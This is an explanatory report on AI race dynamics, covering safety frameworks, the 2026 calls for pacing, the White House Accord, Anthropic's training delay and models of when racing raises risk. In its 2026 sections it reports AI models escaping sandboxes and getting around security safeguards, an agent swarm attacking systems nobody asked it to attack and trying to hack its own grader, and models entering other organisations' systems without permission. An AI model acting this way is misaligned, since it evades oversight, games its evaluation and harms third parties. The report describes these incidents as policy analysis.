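Anthropic responds to the charge that it has joined the race it warned about by appealing to the "race to the top", the theory that a successful company with good safety practices leads its competitors to adopt them. Amodei says this means proving that responsible practices are affordable and then using competition for staff, customers and reputation to spread them, rather than hurrying to build safe AI before somebody builds unsafe AI.

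Amodei's best example of influencing rivals is hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, since skilled researchers are scarce and many care about safety. But Amodei is describing the success of his own strategy, he names no practice or company here, and a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it.

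Written safety frameworks have spread among AI developers since 2023. Anthropic published its policy in September of that year, and OpenAI (2023) followed on December 18. In May 2024, Google DeepMind published what *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* counts as the third. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers with such policies. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic says some companies have installed filters similar to its own against biological weapons requests.

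The order of events fits the theory, but the companies may also have been responding to the same outside influences. METR, a non-profit evaluator then called ARC Evals, introduced the idea of these policies in 2023. Anthropic credited the group in its first version, along with government proposals in Britain, the European Union and the United States. The British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and at the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks. OpenAI and Google might have written theirs at about the same time without Anthropic, though its example probably made the work easier.

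Adopting a safety framework may also change little. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the 2025 version for clearer thinking but concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment", because it does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. An analysis of Google's latest framework finds that it still relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public about three weeks before publishing any safety document for it.

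Permission to relax precautions also spread among the leading companies. By April 2026, all three had written some version of the argument that a company's precautions are worth less when a rival is careless. If a respected company's example can lead others to raise their standards, its retreat can make it easier for them to defend lowering theirs. Nobody has shown that Anthropic's retreat had this effect, and all three may have noticed the same problem independently.

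Amodei concedes that the theory has a built-in conflict. A company can do more to raise its rivals' standards when it leads, but leading also accelerates the field. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Its decision to hold back Claude in 2022 supports his claim, but its pitch to investors a year later weakens it. According to TechCrunch, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

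The hiring mechanism also has limited reach. Few of the people Chinese companies recruit are choosing between them and Anthropic, so these companies learn little from a rejected offer in San Francisco. Published work can spread further. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released a risk management framework with danger thresholds similar to those in Western frameworks, although international summits had also made such frameworks familiar by then.

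Nobody can observe how the AI industry would have developed without Anthropic. Its founders might have stayed at OpenAI and made it more careful, or lost the arguments there and changed nothing. Google might have felt less pressure to release models, or less pressure to publish safety policies. The record is compatible with Anthropic having raised standards, sped up the race, or both, and counting safety frameworks cannot separate these effects.

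If competition for staff spreads good practice, a practice should appear first at the companies that lose the most candidates for lacking it, and later or not at all at companies that recruit from a different pool. If governments or outside researchers are responsible, it should appear at about the same time in both groups of companies. Records of declined job offers could help distinguish between these explanations, but the companies have not published them.

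## What happened when rival companies called for a slowdown in 2026

In the second half of 2026, the heads of several rival American AI companies publicly agreed that AI development needed to slow down. Events from June to December are therefore a test of whether shared worry can restrain a race. OpenAI and Anthropic each put off training new models, but they did so separately. No agreement limited any company's pace, and the American government opposed a slowdown.

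### From a condition to a plan

In June, Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers verifiably did so too. Four months earlier it had dropped its promise to pause alone, so the new statement left restraint possible but made it depend on rivals. The statement was also weaker than a promise, and a slowdown would have been hard to verify because developers kept most of their training plans secret.

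In July, employees of frontier developers signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. Employees cannot make commitments for their companies, but the companies depend on them. The signatures were also evidence that the worry extended beyond a few chief executives.

OpenAI then slowed down unilaterally. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on August 18 that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment for testing models. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) dates an OpenAI training delay to September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet. The two articles may describe the same pause.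 Both attribute the decision to an accident at OpenAI, and neither indicates that a rival had offered to slow down in return.

On September 12, Amodei (2026) developed the petition's phrase into a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. One reason he gave was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. The other was his alarm at an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program grading them.

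The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the internet. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. By 2026, he argued, an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps:

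1. Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible and they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which helps outsiders see what a company is doing but does not slow it down. The second step would affect the pace directly, but Amodei warned that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law, for example, restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products. The part of the plan that would have slowed the American companies together therefore depended on the US government.

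Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft agreed within hours, according to Michael Parekh, who writes the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to many AI developers, disagreed.

Altman's response suggests that the agreement required little. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, and said that pacing did not mean stopping. A company could do all of this without changing its schedule. Altman also warned against concentrating power over AI in a few hands. That concern gives a developer a reason to stay in the race, since dropping back would leave more of that power to its rivals.

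### A gift to China or a way to contain it

President Trump, House Speaker Mike Johnson and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent answered the call for a slowdown by arguing that the United States must not lose to China. Parekh writes that Washington called the proposal a hoax. Some of the hostility may have been personal, since Basu (2026) describes Amodei as a "MAGA bogeyman" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Basu also writes that Trump increasingly treated American dominance in AI as central to his legacy.

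Reports in the *Global Times*, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, treated the same proposal as a way to preserve American dominance. The paper often takes a more nationalist line than Chinese diplomats do, so its reports are better evidence of how Chinese commentators understood the idea than of how Beijing would have answered a formal offer.

Both readings had some basis in what Amodei wrote. His first two steps would bind only companies in democratic countries, so an American official could reasonably ask what China would do in the meantime. But he also wanted to keep the export controls on chips while seeking China's cooperation, and said that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI". A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the plan was meant to keep China behind the United States.

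The same plan for a slowdown can look to each country like an advantage for the other. Suppose American developers are three months ahead and both countries are advancing at the same speed. If only the Americans halve their speed, China catches up in six months. If both countries halve their speed, the Chinese developers need six months instead of three to reach the Americans' current position, so the American lead doubles in time.

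Martin Chorzempa says Chinese developers see themselves as mainly following American ones. If that is right, the American fear would be exaggerated, because Chinese developers would have less to copy if American developers slowed down. The Chinese objection would remain, because Chinese developers would still be behind and still face the chip controls.

Amodei and his American critics agree on more than the critics' reaction suggests. They all believe the United States is the responsible actor. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that stopping AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. He and his critics disagree about how much of its lead the United States can give up for safety.

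The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) sides with Amodei on this point in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that Washington has other ways to slow China down. That may persuade an American official, but the claim about slowing China down would confirm what the *Global Times* had told its readers.

### The White House Accord

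On September 29, 17 days after Amodei's first essay, Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company leaders as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Huang of Nvidia.

The companies accepted four layers of control over their most advanced models. First, they would monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, in training and in use, and prevent it from hacking into other systems. A separate internal team would check that these controls worked, and an independent outsider would check them again. Finally, an independent committee of the board would receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixed any problems.

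The hacking clause responded to real failures. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which could help rivals understand one another's intentions.

None of the accord's four layers limits how fast a company may train or release models, so Huang, who had opposed Amodei's call for pacing, could sign it without changing his mind. The accord also has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves, although the text allows for laws later.

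Accounts of what the companies had agreed differed even at the signing ceremony. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated the job as done. If Sacks was right, the government had finished its part, but Amodei's second step still required it to do more.

### Business as usual, and faster

On the day of the accord, OpenAI held its annual developer conference and presented a new personal assistant and other products designed to make AI more persistent and independent. During Altman's speech, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, employees' worry did not change decisions even within one company.

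The companies were also raising money. Basu writes that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Altman had put off a public share sale, but not private fundraising, until the company could "make confident safety decisions". In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

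Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19. Its initial public offering raised $81 billion, the most on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Earlier that month Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra.

This doesn't prove that the companies' worries were insincere. A developer that expects its rivals to continue needs money to keep up with them, and safety research needs money too. But each new round of funding may make it harder for a company to act on its warnings and slow down later, because its investors have paid for growth.

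Development was speeding up. Anthropic had invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the speedup to help from AI.

### What Anthropic delayed

On November 30, Amodei published a second essay proposing a law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh describes its five principles. Companies would assess a frontier model's risks when they began training it, when they began using it internally, and before they released it. Government or licensed outside testers could block training and release. Evaluators would work inside the companies. Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. They could not train or deploy models beyond certain capability levels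 unless safety and security had improved to match.

Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits over harm. Both positions would leave Anthropic with less legal certainty. He also supports tighter export controls, so the essay is no more reassuring to Chinese readers than the first.

Amodei announced three kinds of delay at Anthropic in the same essay, and news reports sometimes conflated them. For instance, the headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, mentions a release, but the six-week delay applied to training.

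| Measure | What Anthropic held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Training delay | Pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, for its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Until it is better at detecting misuse |
| Waiting period | Use of a new frontier model in research on making later models more capable | 14 days after training |

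Anthropic delayed pretraining its next frontier Claude model until January because it wanted time to protect its model weights from theft and to improve alignment, the match between what a model does and what its developers intend. Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay and that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by then. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the models already on sale remained available.

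Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. How much a six-week delay matters against China depends on the size of the American lead. Six weeks is about 45 percent of the 93-day lag that Raschka measured between the two countries' best public models. Amodei said American companies were rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and six weeks is 12 to 23 percent of that.

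These percentages probably overstate what Anthropic gave up. While they waited, its researchers could prepare for the next training run and keep improving existing models. The delay was also small compared with the acceleration METR found. Anthropic held back one project, but even if all its capability research had stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year at double speed would have produced as much progress as 92 weeks at the old speed.

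### How much a waiting period slows research

The 14-day waiting period is more novel because it applies directly to recursive self-improvement. Nolan reports that Amodei proposed a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days, far longer than Anthropic's own trial. Safety and security researchers can use the new model during the wait.

The cost of waiting depends on how much better the new model is than the old one, since researchers can keep using the old one. Suppose the new model would make them *k* times as fast. In a wait of *w* days, they complete only as much work as they would have done in *w*/*k* days with the new model, so they lose *w*(1 − 1/*k*) days. The values of *k* below are invented:

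| Speed with the new model, compared with the old | Days lost in 14 | Days lost in 60 | Days lost in 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 | 10 | 15 |
| 1.5 times | 5 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 times | 9 | 40 | 60 |

A developer gives up little by waiting a fixed time after a small improvement, but much more after a large one. It therefore has most to gain by ending the wait early after a large improvement, when researchers most need time to study what they have built. Parekh notes that Amodei calls Anthropic's voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments, so a rival would be unwise to count on the wait lasting in a close race.

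The table also suggests why Amodei might adopt a 14-day wait alone but want a law for a 90-day one. If companies are only a few months apart, the leader can lose five days and stay ahead, but losing 30 could mean losing the lead. A law would impose the same wait on every American frontier developer, but not on developers in China.

### Agreeing on a word

Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. They also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and said that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power.

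Amodei's waiting period limits how quickly developers move from one model to the next, while Altman and Brockman's proposal limits how far AI eventually gets ahead of humans. A developer could race towards OpenAI's limit without breaking it, or observe each of Anthropic's waiting periods and still eventually pass OpenAI's limit. The two companies could both support "pacing" but disagree about whether a particular training run should go ahead.

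Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, had made a similar complaint on November 18. He wrote that nobody knew what pacing meant or how to implement it, so opponents attacked plans its supporters did not hold, and supporters claimed benefits that might never appear. He thought governments would probably try to pace AI eventually, and feared they would choose a flawed method if nobody had prepared a better one.

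This vagueness probably helped the chief executives agree within hours, because they could endorse the idea before anyone had decided which company would have to delay which model.

### Promises that wait for each other

Developers can sincerely promise to slow down if all their rivals do, and the race may still never slow, as in any trust dilemma. Suppose five developers each make this promise. They all keep it if all five slow down, and also if none do. A developer breaks the promise only if the other four slow down and that developer does not.

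One developer willing to go first can change the outcome. If a second will slow down once one has, a third once two have, and so on, all five eventually slow down. But if every other developer will slow down only after at least two others have, the first will be the only one that does.

OpenAI and Anthropic each took a step of this kind, though neither presented it as the start of such a sequence. OpenAI was responding to an accident, and Amodei described Anthropic's delay as holding the company to a higher standard. Each company acted alone after spending months explaining why that was difficult. By early December it was too soon to tell whether Anthropic's delay would lead anyone else to slow down.

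A conditional promise also becomes less likely to take effect as more developers join the race. If a company thinks that each of four rivals is 90 percent likely to keep its word, and that their decisions are independent, it should put the chance that all four will at only 66 percent. With nine rivals, including some in China, the chance falls to 39 percent.

If the thresholds from the earlier pause-or-race example applied here, a company that considered every project equally safe would need to be 37.5 percent sure that all its rivals would slow down. It would join either group, though it would barely meet the threshold with nine rivals. A company that thought itself twice as safe as its rivals would need to be about 86 percent sure, so it would join neither group, even though it considered each rival 90 percent trustworthy. A company that believes it is the responsible one can therefore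 sincerely support a slowdown but never find its conditions for joining met.

A law could replace these separate promises with one rule that takes effect for every American company on the same day. The prospects for such a law were changing at the end of the year because, as Parekh notes, Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress in January. It would not address Trump, Johnson and Bessent's objection, which concerned developers that Congress cannot regulate.

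### Whose interests a slowdown would serve

A Chinese official saw an equal slowdown as containment, and the same calculation applies between companies. Anthropic had the highest-scoring public model in early December. If every developer halved its speed, each rival would need twice as long to reach Anthropic's current level, so the company would benefit commercially from the caution it recommends.

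This motive explains some of the support for pacing better than it explains the rest. Hassabis agreed too, although Google was behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would not directly burden a small start-up. And Anthropic's delay, unlike an industry-wide one, gave its rivals time to catch up.

Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the announcement, at $106.45, after falling below their initial price of $83 the week before. One day's trading cannot show why people bought the shares, and rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had also circulated over the weekend. But if announcing a delay raises a company's value, a rival learns little about its intentions from the announcement, because a company that cared only about its share price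 might do the same.

The staff transfers are better evidence. Amodei said Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees from the teams that build and run its models to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. A company that only wanted to look careful could announce a delay to a training run it was not ready to start. It would be less willing to take experienced people off its next model indefinitely.

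Many people worried about AI remained unconvinced. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, spoke there. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had said Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. Mowshowitz argues that the company is racing to superintelligence in order to lead by example, and that its example is still "woefully inadequate".

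Outsiders have only Amodei's word that the training run would otherwise have begun in November. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic may be able to check the original schedule. Anthropic's decision in January about whether its security and alignment are good enough to begin will be another test. Extending the delay after a rival had released a stronger model would be much more convincing than the first six weeks, which Anthropic began while it was ahead.

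## When racing to be the safer winner lowers the risk, and when it does not

Anthropic was able to delay for six weeks partly because it was ahead. A careful developer can slow down at a dangerous moment while it leads, but once it falls behind, it can only hope that the new leader will slow down. Tests of current models suggest that some developers are more careful than others. If so, the careful ones may have a good reason to race.

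### What a lead could buy

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known case for racing in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expected progress to accelerate enormously once AI could do AI research, and thought the leader might have to pause for six months during that period to make sure its systems were safe, and might also have to move much of its computing power to alignment. He argued that a country with a two-year lead could "cash in" part of it to do this, while one with a two-month lead would have no margin and would rush ahead for fear of its rival.

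Aschenbrenner also cared who won. He feared, as Amodei later did, that a dictator with AI would no longer depend on people who might disobey, which could end the risk of a coup or rebellion. He expected the winner to set the rules. Once the United States was clearly going to win, he thought, it would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of AI. In return, China would accept safety standards and limits on the technology's spread.

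He thought it "fanciful" to hope for a safety treaty before then. In his view, the arms control of the 1980s was stable because both sides kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so a country that secretly built more would gain little. An AI treaty would be less stable if a lead of a few months were decisive, because a country could gain that lead by breaking the treaty.

Later versions of the argument are less dramatic. Anthropic, which wants an American lead of 12 to 24 months, says that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei added that carefully built AI would be among the best defences against AI that others built carelessly.

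By Aschenbrenner's standard, the race has not produced a safe lead. The best public American models are about three months ahead of the best Chinese ones, which is much closer to the two months he considers too short than to the two years he considers safe. A six-month delay would be about twice as long as that lead.

How a developer gets its lead also matters. If it doubles its speed for a year while its rival's speed stays the same, it makes two years of progress and ends up a year ahead. If it then stops for a year to work on safety, it has taken two years to make that progress, as long as if it had never sped up. The only difference is that it has moved a year of safety work from weaker models to a stronger one.

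That could still be worthwhile if, as Amodei argues, researchers can learn much more from a stronger model. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that many precautions, such as laws and international agreements, take time however good the models are. They add that a test that reveals a danger helps little if the developer is under too much competitive pressure to stop. And if the rival doubles its speed too, neither side has a lead that would give it time for safety work.

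Chip controls avoid part of this problem because they slow the rival, which creates a lead without the leader giving up any of its own safety work. But the controls may make the rival more determined to catch up.

The system for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, which Aschenbrenner cites as a precedent for writing the rules from a position of strength, supports him less than it seems to. Under that system, the United States offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology. But the United States failed to win Soviet agreement to international control from 1945 to 1949, when it had the only nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, when the Soviet Union had a large arsenal and helped to sponsor it. In that case, the rivals agreed on rules when neither could dominate the other.

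### A test for joining the race

Any benefit from a careful competitor has to outweigh the extra pressure it puts on everyone. The following test is this report's own illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose a rival with a safety level of *q* will build superintelligence if nobody else does. A newcomer with a safety level of *s* would win with probability *w*. Its arrival also makes both developers hurry, which lowers their safety levels by *a*. If the newcomer joins, the chance of avoiding disaster changes by:

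*w*(*s* − *q*) − *a*

With *s* = 0.8, *q* = 0.6 and *w* = 0.3, the first part is 0.06. Joining therefore helps if the loss from added pressure is 0.05, but does harm if the loss is 0.07, even though the newcomer is safer than its rival.

A newcomer's carefulness lowers the risk only if it wins, but the pressure it adds raises the risk whoever wins, so a developer with little chance of winning has a weak case for joining, however careful it is. The table shows how much added pressure would cancel the benefit of joining, first for a newcomer that is 0.2 safer than its rival and then for one that mistakenly thinks it is 0.4 safer.

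| Newcomer's chance of winning | True limit on *a* | Limit the newcomer believes in |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 30% | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 60% | 0.12 | 0.24 |

If the real cost falls between the two limits, the newcomer will join in good faith and make a disaster more likely.

Anthropic's "race to the top" argument depends on the value of *a*. If a company's example raises everyone's safety by more than its competition lowers it, *a* is negative and joining the race can lower the risk even if the company never wins, though nobody has measured either effect.

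If a permanent dictatorship counts as a disaster, the test can also cover misuse, which would lower *q* for an authoritarian rival. How bad a disaster it is depends on one's values. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" implied that it was as bad as extinction or worse. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who took the opposite view when discussing whether an atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. He thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

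### When each side overestimates itself

The same test works for a developer that is already racing and deciding whether to speed up. Here, *w* is how much speeding up would raise its chance of winning.

Suppose two developers each have a safety level of 0.7, but each believes its own is 0.8 and its rival's is 0.6. If one speeds up alone, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 80 percent, but the added pressure lowers both safety levels by 0.04. Each developer thinks its better odds would raise the winner's expected safety level by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so after subtracting the 0.04 it expects a net gain of 0.02. Both therefore speed up. Their chances of winning return to 50 percent, and the pressure from both lowers their safety levels from 0.7 to 0.62.

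Neither developer sees a reason to reverse its decision, because slowing down alone would cut its chance of winning to 20 percent and, by its own estimates, make a disaster more likely.

Racing can raise the risk of disaster even if one developer is right that it is the safer one. Suppose the first developer's safety level is really 0.8 and the second's is 0.6, but the second believes the reverse. Both speed up, and the chance of avoiding disaster falls from 70 to 62 percent. If the first had held back while the second sped up, the chance would have fallen to 60 percent. The safer developer was right to race if its rival would have raced anyway. If the rival sped up only in response, the safer developer's decision lowered the chance of avoiding disaster by 8 percentage points.

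### Does it matter who builds it?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think a careful, well-meaning developer would do no better than a careless one. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that current methods do not produce AI that does what its operators intend. Developers would normally learn how to do this through a lot of trial and error, but superintelligence leaves no room for error. The Chernobyl disaster happened even though scientists understood the reactor and its operators had safety manuals they could have followed. Yudkowsky and Soares say AI developers have neither that understanding nor such manuals.

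If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, *s* and *q* are both close to zero, and so is the benefit of replacing one winner with another. Extra pressure would also do little damage, because there would be hardly any safety to lose. Racing would do harm by making development harder to stop. Suppose governments have a 10 percent chance of stopping all development if the careful developer stays out of the race, and a 5 percent chance if it joins. If nobody can control superintelligence, joining halves humanity's chance of avoiding disaster.

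With the original safety levels of 0.8 and 0.6, a 30 percent chance of winning and no added pressure, joining would instead raise the chance of avoiding disaster from 64 to about 68 percent. So the two sides could agree on how racing affects the chance of a stop and still disagree on whether to race.

Amodei says the risk of building AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they will hold it back if something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds. He thinks good choices could make the risk very small, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this optimistic view more than he argues for it.

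Gray Swan's tests of current models give Amodei some support, since the wide range of cheating rates suggests that developers' choices affect how AI behaves. But Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is about AI far more capable than the people who built it. A method that works on today's models could fail on such a system, and developers might not get a second attempt. Anthropic's willingness to stop would help only if the company got evidence in time that it was wrong.

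### A prize worth attacking

Katzke and Futerman argue that the reasons for racing undermine it, partly because a rival that expected to be overpowered might attack first.

They consider three ways in which a state might avoid this danger. Its rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the rival would not be racing and there would be no need to hurry. The state might work in secret, but the project would need huge amounts of electricity and equipment, which are hard to hide, and Soviet spies penetrated even the Manhattan Project. Or the rival might not attack because it expected to win the race. In that case the race would be close, and the leading state would not have the extra time it had planned to use for safety.

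Better protection against spies would not solve the problem, because a rival that cannot keep up by stealing the leader's work has a stronger reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman apply the same reasoning to loss of control. If AI improved gradually, other states could keep up, so a decisive advantage would probably require very rapid progress. That would leave little time to work out how to control the AI.

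Aschenbrenner foresaw the danger of a last-minute attack and intended his offer to China to prevent one. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the United States would first have to reach superintelligence without provoking a war. It would then have to intimidate the Chinese government into accepting its terms, or disarm and overthrow that government without unacceptable harm. They also question whether the United States would use its victory to set up a safety system.

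Chinese leaders would also have reason to doubt the offer, because a United States strong enough to overpower China could break its promise not to interfere. They would have more reason to believe a promise made earlier, while they could still retaliate if the United States broke it. But by making the promise then, the United States would give up its chance of a decisive victory.

Supporters of racing can also reply that a preventive war is unlikely. Rendall and colleagues concede that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over work that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and AI work might stop looking harmless if AI were visibly improving itself at great speed.

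Katzke and Futerman's argument is strongest against a project to gain permanent dominance. It applies less to Anthropic's 2026 position, which describes a contest with no finish line. Katzke and Futerman also accept that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. But a country in a continuing contest gains less by winning any one stage, so it should also accept less risk to stay ahead.

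### Winning without dominating

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner would dominate. If we number successive levels of AI capability, a country at level 30 might easily overpower one at level 15, but not one at level 29. The size of the lead would then matter more than who reached a given level first.

A large lead would also be hard to keep, because a rival could steal a model or, if it could not keep up, sabotage the project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rate AI companies' security in 2025 at about two or three on a five-level scale, where level five can keep out the most capable state attackers.

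Supporters of racing reply that a small lead could grow. Anthropic argues that extra computing power lets researchers run more experiments and find better methods, and that this advantage compounds as AI takes over more of the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid improvement would also make loss of control more likely, and that no country would dominate if control were lost.

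If the winner would not dominate, there is less to fear from coming second, but coming first also protects people less. The test for joining assumed that only the winner's AI could cause a disaster. Suppose instead that both developers finish, that either system could cause a disaster, and that the two risks are independent. With safety levels of 0.8 and 0.6, the chance that both systems are safe is 48 percent, compared with 60 percent if only the less careful developer had built one. The safer developer has therefore made a disaster more likely by joining, even if it put no pressure on its rival.

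Amodei's defensive AI could reverse this result. In the example, the careful developer's system would have to raise its rival's safety level from 0.6 to more than 0.75, by catching attacks by the rival's AI or helping to repair that AI's flaws. The case for a safer competitor then depends on how carefully the competitor builds its own superintelligence and whether defence works against superintelligence.

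Defending against uncontrolled AI would not be enough by itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list dangers that would remain even if every system did what its owner wanted, such as a preventive war, a dictator using AI to take over, or a gradual transfer of power from people to machines.

### Racing when it serves nobody

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, distinguishes what people are doing from what would benefit them. Chess champions could play fiercely at an event where all the prizes were for checkers. Similarly, companies and countries could rush to build AI even if rushing was bad for them.

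She imagines cities competing to drag wooden horses through their own gates. Each horse could contain treasure or enemy soldiers. Competition from other cities is a poor reason for a city to want the biggest horse inside its walls.

Grace thinks the distinction matters because developers use the race to justify endangering other people and to argue that trying to coordinate is pointless. Both arguments hold only if hurrying is in a developer's interest. If a rival is hurrying because it wrongly believes this, evidence about the danger might persuade it to stop.

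A supporter of racing could argue that the harm from a rival's unsafe AI would not stay in the rival's country. A country that refused to build advanced AI would still be in danger, so one with good safety testing might do better to build it first. This argument works only if the tests can detect hidden dangers in a system, and if the first system somehow protects everyone from later ones. It also assumes that the rival would keep racing whatever anyone else did.

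Rendall and colleagues question that last assumption. They write that China is not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but might start if it became convinced a race was under way. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that his essay, by treating AI as a matter of national security, helps create the dangerous world it describes. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* argues that Anthropic's confidence in its views on the subject is unfounded.

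These critics have a point about how uncertain China's intentions are, but the evidence does not prove them right either. Some Chinese companies openly aim for AGI, and they might continue even if the Chinese government had no plan to race. American restraint would help most if it changed what those companies or their government did.

### The most optimistic developer decides

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg used the term "unilateralist's curse" for a problem that arises when several well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everyone. Each decides separately whether the action would do good, so a harmful action happens if even one of them misjudges it. The person who acts tends to be the one who most overestimated the benefits.

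Suppose a new AI company would make the race more dangerous, and each group considering founding one has a 10 percent chance of mistakenly thinking it would help. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of a harmful new company is 10 percent with one group, 41 percent with five, and 65 percent with ten.

People who expected to be only slightly more careful than the existing AI laboratories had little reason to start another. The founders of safety-minded companies therefore probably include more than their share of people who overestimated how careful they would be, although some may have been right. A founder can partly correct for this by asking why others with the same evidence did not start a company.

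Rendall and colleagues apply the unilateralist's curse to superintelligence. Even developers who try to be responsible will disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious may decide for everyone. Releasing a dangerous open-weight model is an especially clear case, because one developer can do it alone and nobody can take the copies back. The curse could also affect attempts to stop a rival. If several countries could attack a data center, the most alarmed country would decide whether there was a war.

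The argument applies less well to other parts of the race. If all the developers rely on the same flawed safety test, they are likely to make the same mistakes, so ten developers may be only slightly more likely to go wrong than one. Most groups need chips and electricity from others to train a frontier model, so suppliers and governments can sometimes stop them. A company that cuts corners for profit is not acting on a mistaken view of the common good, so better information about the danger may not change what it does.

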